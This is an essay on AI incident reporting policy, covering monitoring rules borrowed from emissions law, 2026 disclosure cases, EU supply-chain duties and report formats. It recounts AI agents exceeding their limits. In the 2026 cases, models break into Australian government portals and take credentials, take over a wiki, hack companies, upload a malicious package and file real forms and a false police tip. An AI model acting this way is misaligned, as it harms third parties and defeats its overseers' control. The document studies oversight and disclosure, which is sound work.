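American power plants measure some of their pollution continuously, so nobody has to declare that a reportable event has occurred. Under the federal acid rain program, a plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. If regulators counted missing readings as zero, a plant could save money by letting its monitor fail.

Federal rules remove most of this incentive by replacing missing readings with estimates that become less favorable as the monitor becomes less reliable. In the online federal code (eCFR), *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets four levels of estimate according to the monitor's "availability", the share of the plant's operating hours for which it has valid readings. Under *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the calculation covers a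 unit's latest 8,760 operating hours (the number of hours in a year) once the unit has run for long enough, so a monitor can miss 438 of them and still reach 95%.

Suppose a monitor reads 400 parts per million of sulfur dioxide just before it fails and 420 just after it restarts, an average of 410. Over the previous 720 valid hours, 90% of readings were at or below 520, 95% were at or below 560, and the highest was 700. The maximum concentration the plant could produce is 2,000. For every missing hour, the plant must report the following value:

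| Availability | 6-hour gap | 20-hour gap | 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 410 | 410 | 520 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 410 | 560 | 560 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Below 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the true level during the 30-hour gap was 410 and the gas flow was steady, a plant with a reliable monitor would report 27% too much pollution for those hours. A plant in the worst group would report almost five times too much and need allowances to match, so repairing the monitor would usually be cheaper.

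The rule still leaves some room for abuse. A plant with a reliable monitor could switch it off for a few unusually dirty hours and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. The rule also allows lower estimates if a plant can show that its pollution controls were working during the gap, which is fair to careful operators but gives inspectors more to check.

An AI authority could use the same principle. OpenAI had not run its misconduct-detection software on the tests that led to the break-in, so a feed of alerts alone would have shown zero for them, as if the agents had behaved perfectly. A missing-data rule would have required OpenAI to report the tests as unmonitored and let the authority assume the worst until the company reviewed a sample.

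The numbers would be harder to set for AI, because nothing limits how many times agents can misbehave in the way that the sulfur in a plant's fuel limits how much sulfur dioxide it can emit. AI companies also pay no charge for each alert, so an unfavorable estimate would need another consequence, such as an inspection or a pause in testing. The simplest version would require developers to report the share of agent runs they had monitored and explain any share below 95%.

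A company could also keep its monitor running but make it less sensitive. Stein and colleagues warn that companies that must report misuse may look for it less thoroughly. Power plants test their emissions monitors on gas of known concentration. An authority could similarly plant examples of misconduct in a developer's logs and measure how many the developer's software detects.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

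Most of the data that Stein and colleagues want are totals containing no personal information. Chat logs are the exception, because people tell AI systems about their health, work and families. Stein and colleagues propose collecting anonymized logs only from users who consent, although those users may behave differently from everyone else. Removing names is often not enough to anonymize a log, since details in the conversation may identify the user.

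Privacy is less of an obstacle for internal tests, where the agents mostly exchange messages with one another rather than with customers. The logs could still contain private data that the agents had obtained, as they did at Hugging Face, so only investigators should see them. An authority could therefore start with daily totals from internal tests and leave out customers' conversations.

Totals can reveal trade secrets, however. Figures on use by sector could show rivals which markets a developer has neglected. If only two developers supply a sector, each can subtract its own figure from a published total and learn the other's. McKernon and colleagues would keep their registry confidential but let the public search whether a model is registered. That is the right starting point for a live connection too, but Stein and colleagues note that where governments have promised full confidentiality,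 commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. If the authority published industry totals after a delay, and only when enough companies contributed, outsiders could check whether it was acting on what it knew.

The amount of work would depend mainly on who had to connect. Complying with the Commerce Department's abandoned survey rule would have taken each company about 330 hours a year. A live connection would probably take more time at first, because developers would have to build and test it, but less for each report afterward. Wasi and colleagues warn that technical standards can shut out small firms that cannot afford to comply, and call for free reference software and shared public infrastructure. The NRC maintains the secure device at each nuclear plant and everything beyond it, while the plant's operator supplies the software that extracts the readings. Most operators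 use an interface from the same vendor.

The authority would also need staff to read the data. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request one kind of data, analyze it and judge how useful it is before deciding what to request next. An authority could begin by asking the 15 or so largest developers for three daily figures: the number of agent runs, the share of those runs that were monitored, and the number of unauthorized connections. That would be about 45 numbers a day, few enough for a small team to follow up every unexplained rise.

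## Do AI companies disclose incidents without being compelled?

In 2026 AI companies disclosed some incidents that no law clearly required them to, and kept quiet about others until outsiders exposed them. No American safe harbor clearly covered reports about a developer's own misbehaving models, so the record doesn't show how companies would behave with the legal protection that supporters of voluntary sharing want. It does show how long some incidents went unnoticed.

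Pressure on the companies grew during the year. The European Commission could fine developers from August 2. The White House demanded reports in October, after Anthropic had disclosed incidents involving government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called compliance "not optional", according to Cross (2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Disclosures made since then are poor evidence of what companies disclose without pressure.

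### The cases of 2026

The table covers the main cases except the Hugging Face break-in. A dash means that the date is missing, not that the company skipped the step.

| Case | Event | Company detected it | Told those affected | Told a government | Became public | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 (the agency affected); September 19 (prime minister's office) | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
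| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | About two months, including part of June | Weeks before September 4 | — | European Commission, date undisclosed | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | — | — | — | Mid-September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity-test incidents | — | — | — | — | July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic |
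| Anthropic's test model and 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | — | By October 9 | By October 9 (the government was the party affected) | October 9 | News outlets |
| Anthropic's model and a false tip to Philadelphia police | — | — | October 7 | October 7 (the police were the party affected) | October 9 | News outlets |

The Medicare breach began when OpenAI asked an internal model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to the company's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model could not find the figure in published statistics, so it found a way into the non-public part of the portal. There it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's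 medical records.

OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian public bodies without permission. A model used the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool, which supplies credentials for data requests, to obtain configuration details and job logs, Gibson reports. Agents looking at Victorian health data found an exposed access key and used it to take aggregate survey results. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to bypass access controls but failed, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

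Google confirmed the details of an incident involving its Gemini models after *The Wall Street Journal* had published them. In May, the models got onto the open web and broke into three companies' servers while Irregular, an outside cybersecurity firm, was testing them. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes this to an apparently misconfigured test and says the models reportedly took no information.

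Anthropic's four incidents had a similar cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

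Anthropic's October cases involved public forms. Cross reports that agents filed incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website after practice environments failed to load. Nobody had processed the applications when the mistake was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that a model with no information about a case wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a police website about unsolved murders.

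### Slow to notice, slow to tell

The time between an incident and the first notice includes the time the company takes to detect the incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice and California's law limit only the second period, because both start when the developer learns of the incident.

The Medicare breach is the only case in the table with a date for every step. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a day-by-day timeline from documents released in Australia's parliament in November. According to those documents, the breach happened in the early morning of June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

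The laws described earlier would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. If a similar duty had existed there, and OpenAI had detected the breach on August 12, the deadlines would have had these effects:

| Deadline after detection | Latest date for notice | Days saved | Days from breach to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | September 10 | 0 | 83 |
| 15 days, as in California | August 27 | 14 | 69 |
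| 5 days, as in the Code of Practice for cybersecurity breaches | August 17 | 24 | 59 |
| 72 hours, as in New York from 2027 | August 15 | 26 | 57 |

Even the strictest deadline would have left Services Australia unaware for eight weeks. Faster detection would have helped more. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after the break-in began. If OpenAI had found the Medicare breach as quickly and still waited 29 days to send its email, the agency would have known after 38 days.

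OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs, "billions" of them according to Information Age. A deadline that starts at detection gives a company no reason to search its old runs, and arguably gives it a reason not to. A legislature could require regular searches, or have the deadline run from when a competent company would have noticed the incident. Supporters of standing access would go further and have the number of unauthorized connections sent to an authority every day.

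Detection also matters because the same fault can recur. One of the 20 visa applications dates from May and the other 19 from August. If Anthropic had noticed the May application at once and fixed the test, it might have prevented the rest. The Gemini case adds another possible delay, the time an outside tester takes to tell the developer about an incident. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of the incident does not cover that time.

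A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government was partly responsible for this part of the delay, but a company reporting that it has broken into a public agency could be expected to telephone. OpenAI conceded at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

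The email was also wrong or incomplete on an important point. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency relying on the email might not have changed its passwords. OpenAI had taken four weeks to send the notice, so haste does not explain the error. A rule requiring companies to correct early reports would therefore be useful however long they have to write them.

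The other Australian agencies waited at least as long. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The company had identified all four cases in mid-August. It may have handled the most serious cases first, which is sensible if staff are short, but telling the institute that somebody had tried its access controls would not have taken six weeks.

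### What companies had promised

Most of these companies had already promised to share information about risks. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, safety concerns and attempts to get around safeguards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how far all 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They gave a company one point for each indicator on which they found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

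Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

- whether the company shares information with other companies;
- whether it shares information with governments;
- whether it has a forum or other mechanism for sharing;
- whether that forum or mechanism shares information on risks.

The average company scored 53% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Two of the sharing indicators concern a forum or mechanism, but together they can add at most 6.7 percentage points to a company's total, so forum membership by itself cannot account for most of the gap between OpenAI and Apple.

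These scores measure what companies published about keeping their commitments, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that briefed officials privately every month could score zero for sharing information with governments. A more serious problem is that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept the commitments, because the White House had set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and include evidence that the public can check.

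The study is also a poor guide to how companies handle a particular failure, because none of its four sharing indicators measures whether a company disclosed an incident or how long it took. OpenAI, the highest scorer, later kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of the German wiki.

Since the study's cutoff at the end of 2024, the EU and California have made some reporting compulsory, and companies have made more specific promises. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. It also published six reports on behavior seen in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) added that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.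 The framework addresses part of Wang and colleagues' criticism, because outsiders can now compare OpenAI's disclosures with what it promised to publish. OpenAI still decides which cases fit the framework and can change it at any time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach a week after those six reports came out. OpenAI's security team had known about it for five weeks when the framework appeared. OpenAI may have had a good reason to stay silent, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before the reports came out. Information Age reports that government staff were also worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. It is fair to blame OpenAI for the four weeks before it told the agency, but much less so for the two weeks after.

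### Candor and its limits

Supporters of voluntary sharing have some evidence on their side. Anthropic published four embarrassing incidents with a critical assessment of its own models. It also told Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and was planning to publish a report. Journalists reported the incident first, but they may have brought publication forward only slightly. Services Australia learned of its breach from an email that no law required OpenAI to send, and might still not know about it otherwise.

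The German wiki incident is the strongest evidence that AI companies do not always disclose incidents voluntarily. Outside researchers reconstructed the agents' posts from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier but kept it secret while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay quiet, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover its executives.

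OpenAI's explanation, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, was that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior in training, testing and use. This has some merit, since Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code sets no deadline for such an event. However, OpenAI published its own framework 11 days after confirming the incident, so the missing standard cannot have been a great obstacle. Representative Pat Ryan also said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

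Google's silence is harder to judge. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google kept the incident quiet for months, and at least three and a half months passed between the test and the *Journal*'s report. Google may have told the three companies privately, which would have met the most urgent need. But that would not have warned other developers that a misconfigured test could let their models attack real companies, as also happened with Anthropic's models.

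Much of the voluntary disclosure also came after someone else had disclosed first. OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face after Hugging Face's own disclosure, and Anthropic made its first announcement nine days later, on July 30. OpenAI's September framework followed the exposure of the wiki. The later disclosures may still be sincere, but the pattern fits the coordination problem that Kolt and colleagues described: once one company has admitted that its agents escaped, the next admission is easier. A system that needs an outsider to disclose first will work badly for failures that outsiders cannot see.

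Disclosure also had drawbacks for Anthropic, whose reports to the government led to the October demand and to warnings from the White House task force. Other companies could conclude either that they should report quickly or that they would be better off saying nothing. Supporters of safe harbors can reasonably cite this case.

On this evidence, companies often notify victims once they know of the harm, but sometimes weeks late. They are much less reliable about telling the public or reporting failures that have no obvious victim. Compulsory reporting would help most with those failures and with late notification. It would do little about slow detection, which accounted for most of the Medicare delay.

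### Why nobody can count the undisclosed cases

It is tempting to treat the disclosed incidents as a sample and estimate how many others there have been. The difficulty is that two unknown shares separate the incidents that happen from those that companies disclose:

disclosed incidents = all incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents disclosed

The number of incidents companies disclose doesn't show how many occurred. Twelve disclosures would mean 20 incidents if companies detected 80% of incidents and disclosed 75% of those they detected, but 600 if they detected 20% and disclosed 10% of those.

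Incidents that outsiders uncover do not solve the problem, because outsiders can usually find only those that leave evidence outside the developer's own systems. The wiki posts were on a public website, and the Hugging Face intruder left thousands of traces on another company's servers. If a model deceives its developer in an offline test, outsiders have no evidence to find. The public record therefore overrepresents break-ins and underrepresents purely internal failures, by an unknown amount.

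Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method could estimate the total number of AI incidents. If companies disclosed 10 incidents, outsiders independently found five, and two were on both lists, the estimate would be 10 × 5 ÷ 2 = 25 incidents. But the method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In 2026 outsiders' discoveries prompted companies to confirm the same incidents, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also misses incidents that had no chance of appearing on the outsiders' list.

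In its lawsuit, California counts more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Public reports give only 13, counting separately the Hugging Face break-in, the wiki, the disputed RubyGems case, the four Australian agencies and the six September reports. The difference gives a rough idea of the gap between incidents and public reports at one company, but the two figures may not count the same things, since a minor loss of control might not merit a public report. The ratio also can't be applied to Google or Anthropic, which may differ in how much they test, how well they monitor and how they define a loss of control.

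An outside investigator could roughly estimate what share of its incidents a company discloses by examining a random sample of its test runs. Suppose the investigator checks 10,000 runs out of a million and finds four incidents. The best estimate for the million is 400 incidents, with a 95% confidence range of about 110 to 1,020. If the company had disclosed 20 incidents from the million runs, that would be roughly 2% to 18% of the total. The range is wide because incidents are rare, and a larger sample would narrow it. The investigator would need access to all the logs, including those of runs in which the company believed nothing had gone wrong.

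## What developers and deployers must tell each other

A company can report an incident only if it knows about it. In the best-known cases of 2026, the models were running in their developers' own tests, so the developers at least had the logs. Once a company sells a model, the harm occurs at a customer's hospital or hiring department, where the staff usually cannot tell what caused it. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it stopped an intrusion without knowing its source. A hospital can switch off a faulty AI product, but it needs the developer to find the fault and warn other hospitals.

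### The chain of duties in the EU

Many AI products involve two developers, one that trains a general-purpose model and a product maker that builds on it. The EU's AI Act gives each duties toward the next company in the chain.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to tell companies building on those models what they can and cannot do. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to answer those companies' further questions, normally within 14 days. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls the Code's documentation form a natural starting point for makers of high-risk products. But the form covers every general-purpose model, so these makers may need more information than it provides.

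Under Article 25(4), the maker of a high-risk product and each of its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Amendments adopted in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added AI models by name to the list of supplies. They also specified that when a company turns another developer's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and give access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it has clearly said that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use.

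The maker writes instructions for deployers, covering the product's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and need for human supervision. Deployers must monitor the product according to those instructions. If the instructions for software that reads medical scans omit that it reads children's scans poorly, a hospital has no particular reason to check its readings of those scans.

Makers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the product's purpose calls for it. A missed fracture is usually found within days, but a missed tumor may go unnoticed for a year, so six months would be too short for cancer-screening software.

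Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyze data, including data from deployers, on how each product performs throughout its life. In July the European Union removed the Commission's power to impose a template for these monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

Most of these duties start in December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives a start date of August 2, 2028.

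### A dangerous error in a hospital

Suppose that in October 2028 a hospital uses software that reads chest scans and drafts reports for its doctors. The software's maker built it on a general-purpose model that it rents through a cloud company. After the model's developer updates the model, the software starts to miss collapsed lungs. A doctor relies on a draft and sends home a patient, who ends up in intensive care. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a similar case, in which a wrong analysis of a medical image misleads a physician, to show that an AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly.

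| Step | Who tells whom | Basis | Deadline | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital tells the product maker | Article 26(5) | Immediately, which the draft guidance takes to mean 24 hours | Staff blame the doctor and never suspect the software |
| 2 | The hospital tells the importer or distributor and the authority | Article 26(5) | Immediately, after step 1 | The hospital waits for the maker's opinion |
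| 3 | The product maker reports the injury to the authority | Medical device law | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health | The maker decides that the hospital misused the product |
| 4 | The product maker asks the cloud company, which asks the model developer | Contracts, some of them required by Article 25(4) | Whatever the contracts say | The contracts do not cover incidents |
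| 5 | The model developer warns its other customers | Only the duty to keep its documentation up to date | None | It does not know which customers' products read scans |
| 6 | Other product makers warn their hospitals | Article 20, if their products no longer meet the Act's requirements | Immediately | They cannot tell whether the fault affects their products |

Step 3 relies on medical device law because, for medical devices, the AI Act only requires makers to report incidents that breach fundamental-rights obligations. This means the maker doesn't have to report the same injury twice. Article 26(5) makes no such exception for the hospital's notice.

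If the hospital has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. The hospital would have to decide for itself when the software was safe again, and it would need an answer from step 4 to do so sensibly.

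The chain is most likely to fail at steps 4 and 5. The product maker must investigate and cooperate with the authorities, but Schnurr points out that Article 73 puts no equivalent duty on the maker's suppliers. The European Commission's *Article 73* also bars only the maker from altering evidence before informing the authorities, so the model developer could replace the faulty model while the maker was still trying to reproduce the error. The maker usually cannot see the developer's logs either. A good contract would require the developer to keep old versions of the model available and preserve the relevant logs once a customer reports an incident.

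If the maker doesn't answer the hospital within 24 hours, the draft guidance treats the maker as unreachable, and the maker's duties under Article 73 pass to the hospital. The hospital can file a report, but the duties also include an investigation, which it can hardly carry out on software it did not build.

The July amendments could weaken step 4 further. They let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 25, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones. The duties in Article 26 are not among those it can limit, so the hospital would still have to give notice.

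### Developer first, or both at once?

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* has different rules for suspected dangers and actual incidents. A deployer that suspects a danger must inform the provider (the product's maker) or distributor and the authority without undue delay, in any order. A deployer that has identified a serious incident must inform "first the provider" and only then the authority, so the authority could hear about a suspected danger sooner than about a patient's injury.

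A hospital has practical reasons to tell the maker first. The maker knows which other hospitals use the product, and it may be able to switch off the faulty function everywhere within hours. It can also find out whether the software was at fault before officials spend time on the case. If 30 hospitals have the same problem, the authority may prefer one informed report from the maker to a confused report from each hospital.

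However, the maker has an interest in how people describe the incident. The draft guidance excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, so a maker could persuade a hospital that its doctor should have caught the mistake and that there was nothing to report. An authority that had already received the hospital's account could check that claim. Its copy of the account would also show when the maker learned of the incident, which is when the reporting period starts. Officials who received notices about products from several makers might also notice that the products all used the same model.

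American medical device rules use both approaches. When a death is linked to a device, the hospital must report it to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within 10 working days. It normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, by the same deadline.

The choice matters less under the AI Act than it first appears, because the Act requires deployers to notify the maker before the authority but sets no minimum interval between the two notices. A hospital could telephone the maker and email the authority five minutes later. But a cautious legal department might read "first" as a reason to wait for the maker's reply. The Commission could prevent this by saying in its final guidance that deployers should send both notices on the same day. Same-day notice is the better rule when someone has been hurt, because a short notice takes the hospital little effort and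 does not delay the maker's repair.

Some deployers will share less than a hospital would. Article 26(5) does not require police forces to share sensitive operational data, so a maker of facial recognition software may learn that its product failed but not how. Banks and other financial institutions can meet their monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

### Obstacles further up the chain

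Schnurr's June 2026 paper examines the links between product makers and their suppliers. Article 25(4) describes an agreement between the maker and each supplier. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool based on a system of four AI agents, each running on a different developer's model. Read literally, the Act would require the company to sign five agreements, one with the system's supplier and four with model developers it has never dealt with and may not be able to identify. If the agents also search the web, the search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk product, because the connection exists only while the tool is running.

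Suppliers also worry about sharing test results and details of security flaws, which are commercially sensitive and, in some cases, useful to attackers. The Act does not say precisely what help is "necessary", so a supplier with thousands of customers could receive many vague requests. Schnurr warns that some suppliers may respond by refusing to serve makers of high-risk products, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine.

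Schnurr's main remedy is a chain of contracts. The maker would deal only with its direct suppliers, and each supplier would get the information it needed from its own suppliers. Only a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk product would have duties under Article 25(4). Suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms of service, unless they knew about that use and had accepted it. Every request would have to serve a specific legal obligation, and the maker could ask for more information the more a component affected the product's risks.

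The paper also proposes that the method of sharing depend on how sensitive the information is. Suppliers would publish general descriptions and exchange performance data under confidentiality agreements. They could give the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it without passing it on. Suppliers would announce updates and newly found faults without waiting for a customer to ask.

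Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave "support and/or input" to the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions. Their support is relevant because restricting the duty to direct contracts and letting suppliers opt out would save large suppliers a lot of work. Microsoft, for example, hosts other companies' models and sells products built on OpenAI's. But the practical problem exists regardless of who supported the research, because a company cannot sign a contract with another company it cannot identify.

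A chain of contracts works better for routine documentation than for emergencies. In the hospital example, the first hospital's report has to pass through the product maker and the cloud company to reach the model developer. A warning then has to travel back through the cloud company and another product maker to reach a second hospital. If each of these six handovers takes a day, the second hospital keeps using the faulty software for six days after the first notices the problem. Model developers could shorten the delay by giving every product maker and deployer an emergency contact that staff monitor around the clock.

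Schnurr accepts that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when companies need it most, and that contracts may need other mechanisms to support them. One suggestion is an industry-run incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model contract terms. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the history of the missed deadlines.

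### American state laws stop at the developer

If the hospital were in New York, the state's RAISE Act would require almost none of this. Like California's law, it places its duties on developers of frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that it leaves out smaller developers and businesses that merely use AI. The hospital and the product maker would therefore have no reporting duty under either law. The model developer would probably have none for this incident, because a misread scan is not a critical safety incident. Federal device rules would still apply, but they would not cover a faulty product such as hiring software.

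IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that any member of the public in New York will be able to report incidents voluntarily through the same mechanism as developers. The report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of its model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A deployer would struggle to give those reasons, since they may depend on how the model behaved inside the developer's systems.

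### When no developer is watching

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs from those computers, cannot recall a faulty version and may not know who is using the model.

In October 2026, the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on New York's law, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The memo argues that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain because developers of open-weight models are poorly placed to observe incidents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The owners of infected computers would see such an attack first, and the model's developer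 might never see it.

Matias and Zhang would also change which systems New York's RAISE Act covers. The Act's threshold depends on the money and computing power spent on training. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A small downloadable model that controls a hospital's computers could then fall under the law even if it was cheap to train. They also want reporting to cost less, since they think the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid it.

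The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, objected to an earlier draft of the RAISE Act partly because it considered "downstream reporting" infeasible. The Alliance is right that a developer cannot report incidents it does not know about. Governor Kathy Hochul made some allowance for this in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by letting developers describe the limits of what they know about incidents in models that others have modified. But the deployer, the victim or the company hosting the model may have the missing information, and New York's law does not require any of them to supply it.

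EU law requires more of the product maker, but its rules don't suit open-weight models well. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to give documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Article 25(4) also exempts open-source suppliers, except those supplying general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk product is therefore supposed to have a written agreement with the model's developer, even though it may only have downloaded the model. On Schnurr's narrower reading, a developer with no direct contract for the product would owe the maker nothing.

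If the hospital's software ran on an open-weight model, some parts of the investigation would be easier, because the product maker would have the exact version of the model and could keep all its logs, and nobody else could update the model without its knowledge. However, the product maker might have no one to ask about the training data and no list of other users to warn. It could post a notice on the model's download page, but companies that had downloaded the model months earlier might not look there again. An authority could connect failures in several products that used the same model if each report included the model's name and version.

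## Can AI safety information be put into a common format?

Naming the model in every report helps an authority connect failures only if everyone uses the same name. One hospital might name the model, a second the chatbot it runs in, and a third the scan-reading product built on it. An experienced official might realize that all three reports concern the same model, but software that compares text would not match them. A schema avoids this problem by fixing the fields, permitted values and formats in advance.

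AI incident reporting has no widely used standard format. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI failures and found no machine-readable standard that would let the organizations that run them pool their reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had 53. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may have to enter much the same facts on several forms.

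### One break-in, two reports

In July 2026 two companies described the same break-in five days apart.

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An autonomous AI system broke into the company | Models got out of a test and broke into another company |
| Which AI system | Unknown, perhaps a hosted model with its restrictions broken or a downloadable one | OpenAI's own models |
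| Who is reporting | The victim | The developer |

Suppose an authority had received both accounts as reports. An official counting cyberattacks would find one incident, and so would an official counting AI systems that escaped their developer's control. Adding the two counts would give two incidents when there had been only one. A search for OpenAI's name would find the second report but miss the first, which had most of the evidence from the victim's side.

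The two officials might not agree on what to count. About 700 agents joined the attack and ran code on 41 servers, so an official could count it as 1, 41 or 700 incidents. Staff could also undercount by merging two similar reports of separate events.

On July 16, neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so a better form would not have linked the two reports. A common format therefore has to let someone link two records later and correct the cause listed in them.

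### What a standard has to fix

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which events count, and what counts as one event | One record for a whole episode, however many agents took part |
| Fields | What each report must contain | Separate dates for the event, its detection and the first notice |
| Permitted values | Which answers a field accepts | "Testing", "internal use", "public use" or "unknown" |
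| Identifiers | Names for the event, the company, the model and its version | The same event number in the victim's and the developer's reports |
| Severity scale | How to rank events | Levels based on the harm done and the harm that was possible |
| Transport format | How computers package and exchange the record | Dates written as 2026-07-11, because "7/11" means July 11 in the United States and November 7 in most of Europe |

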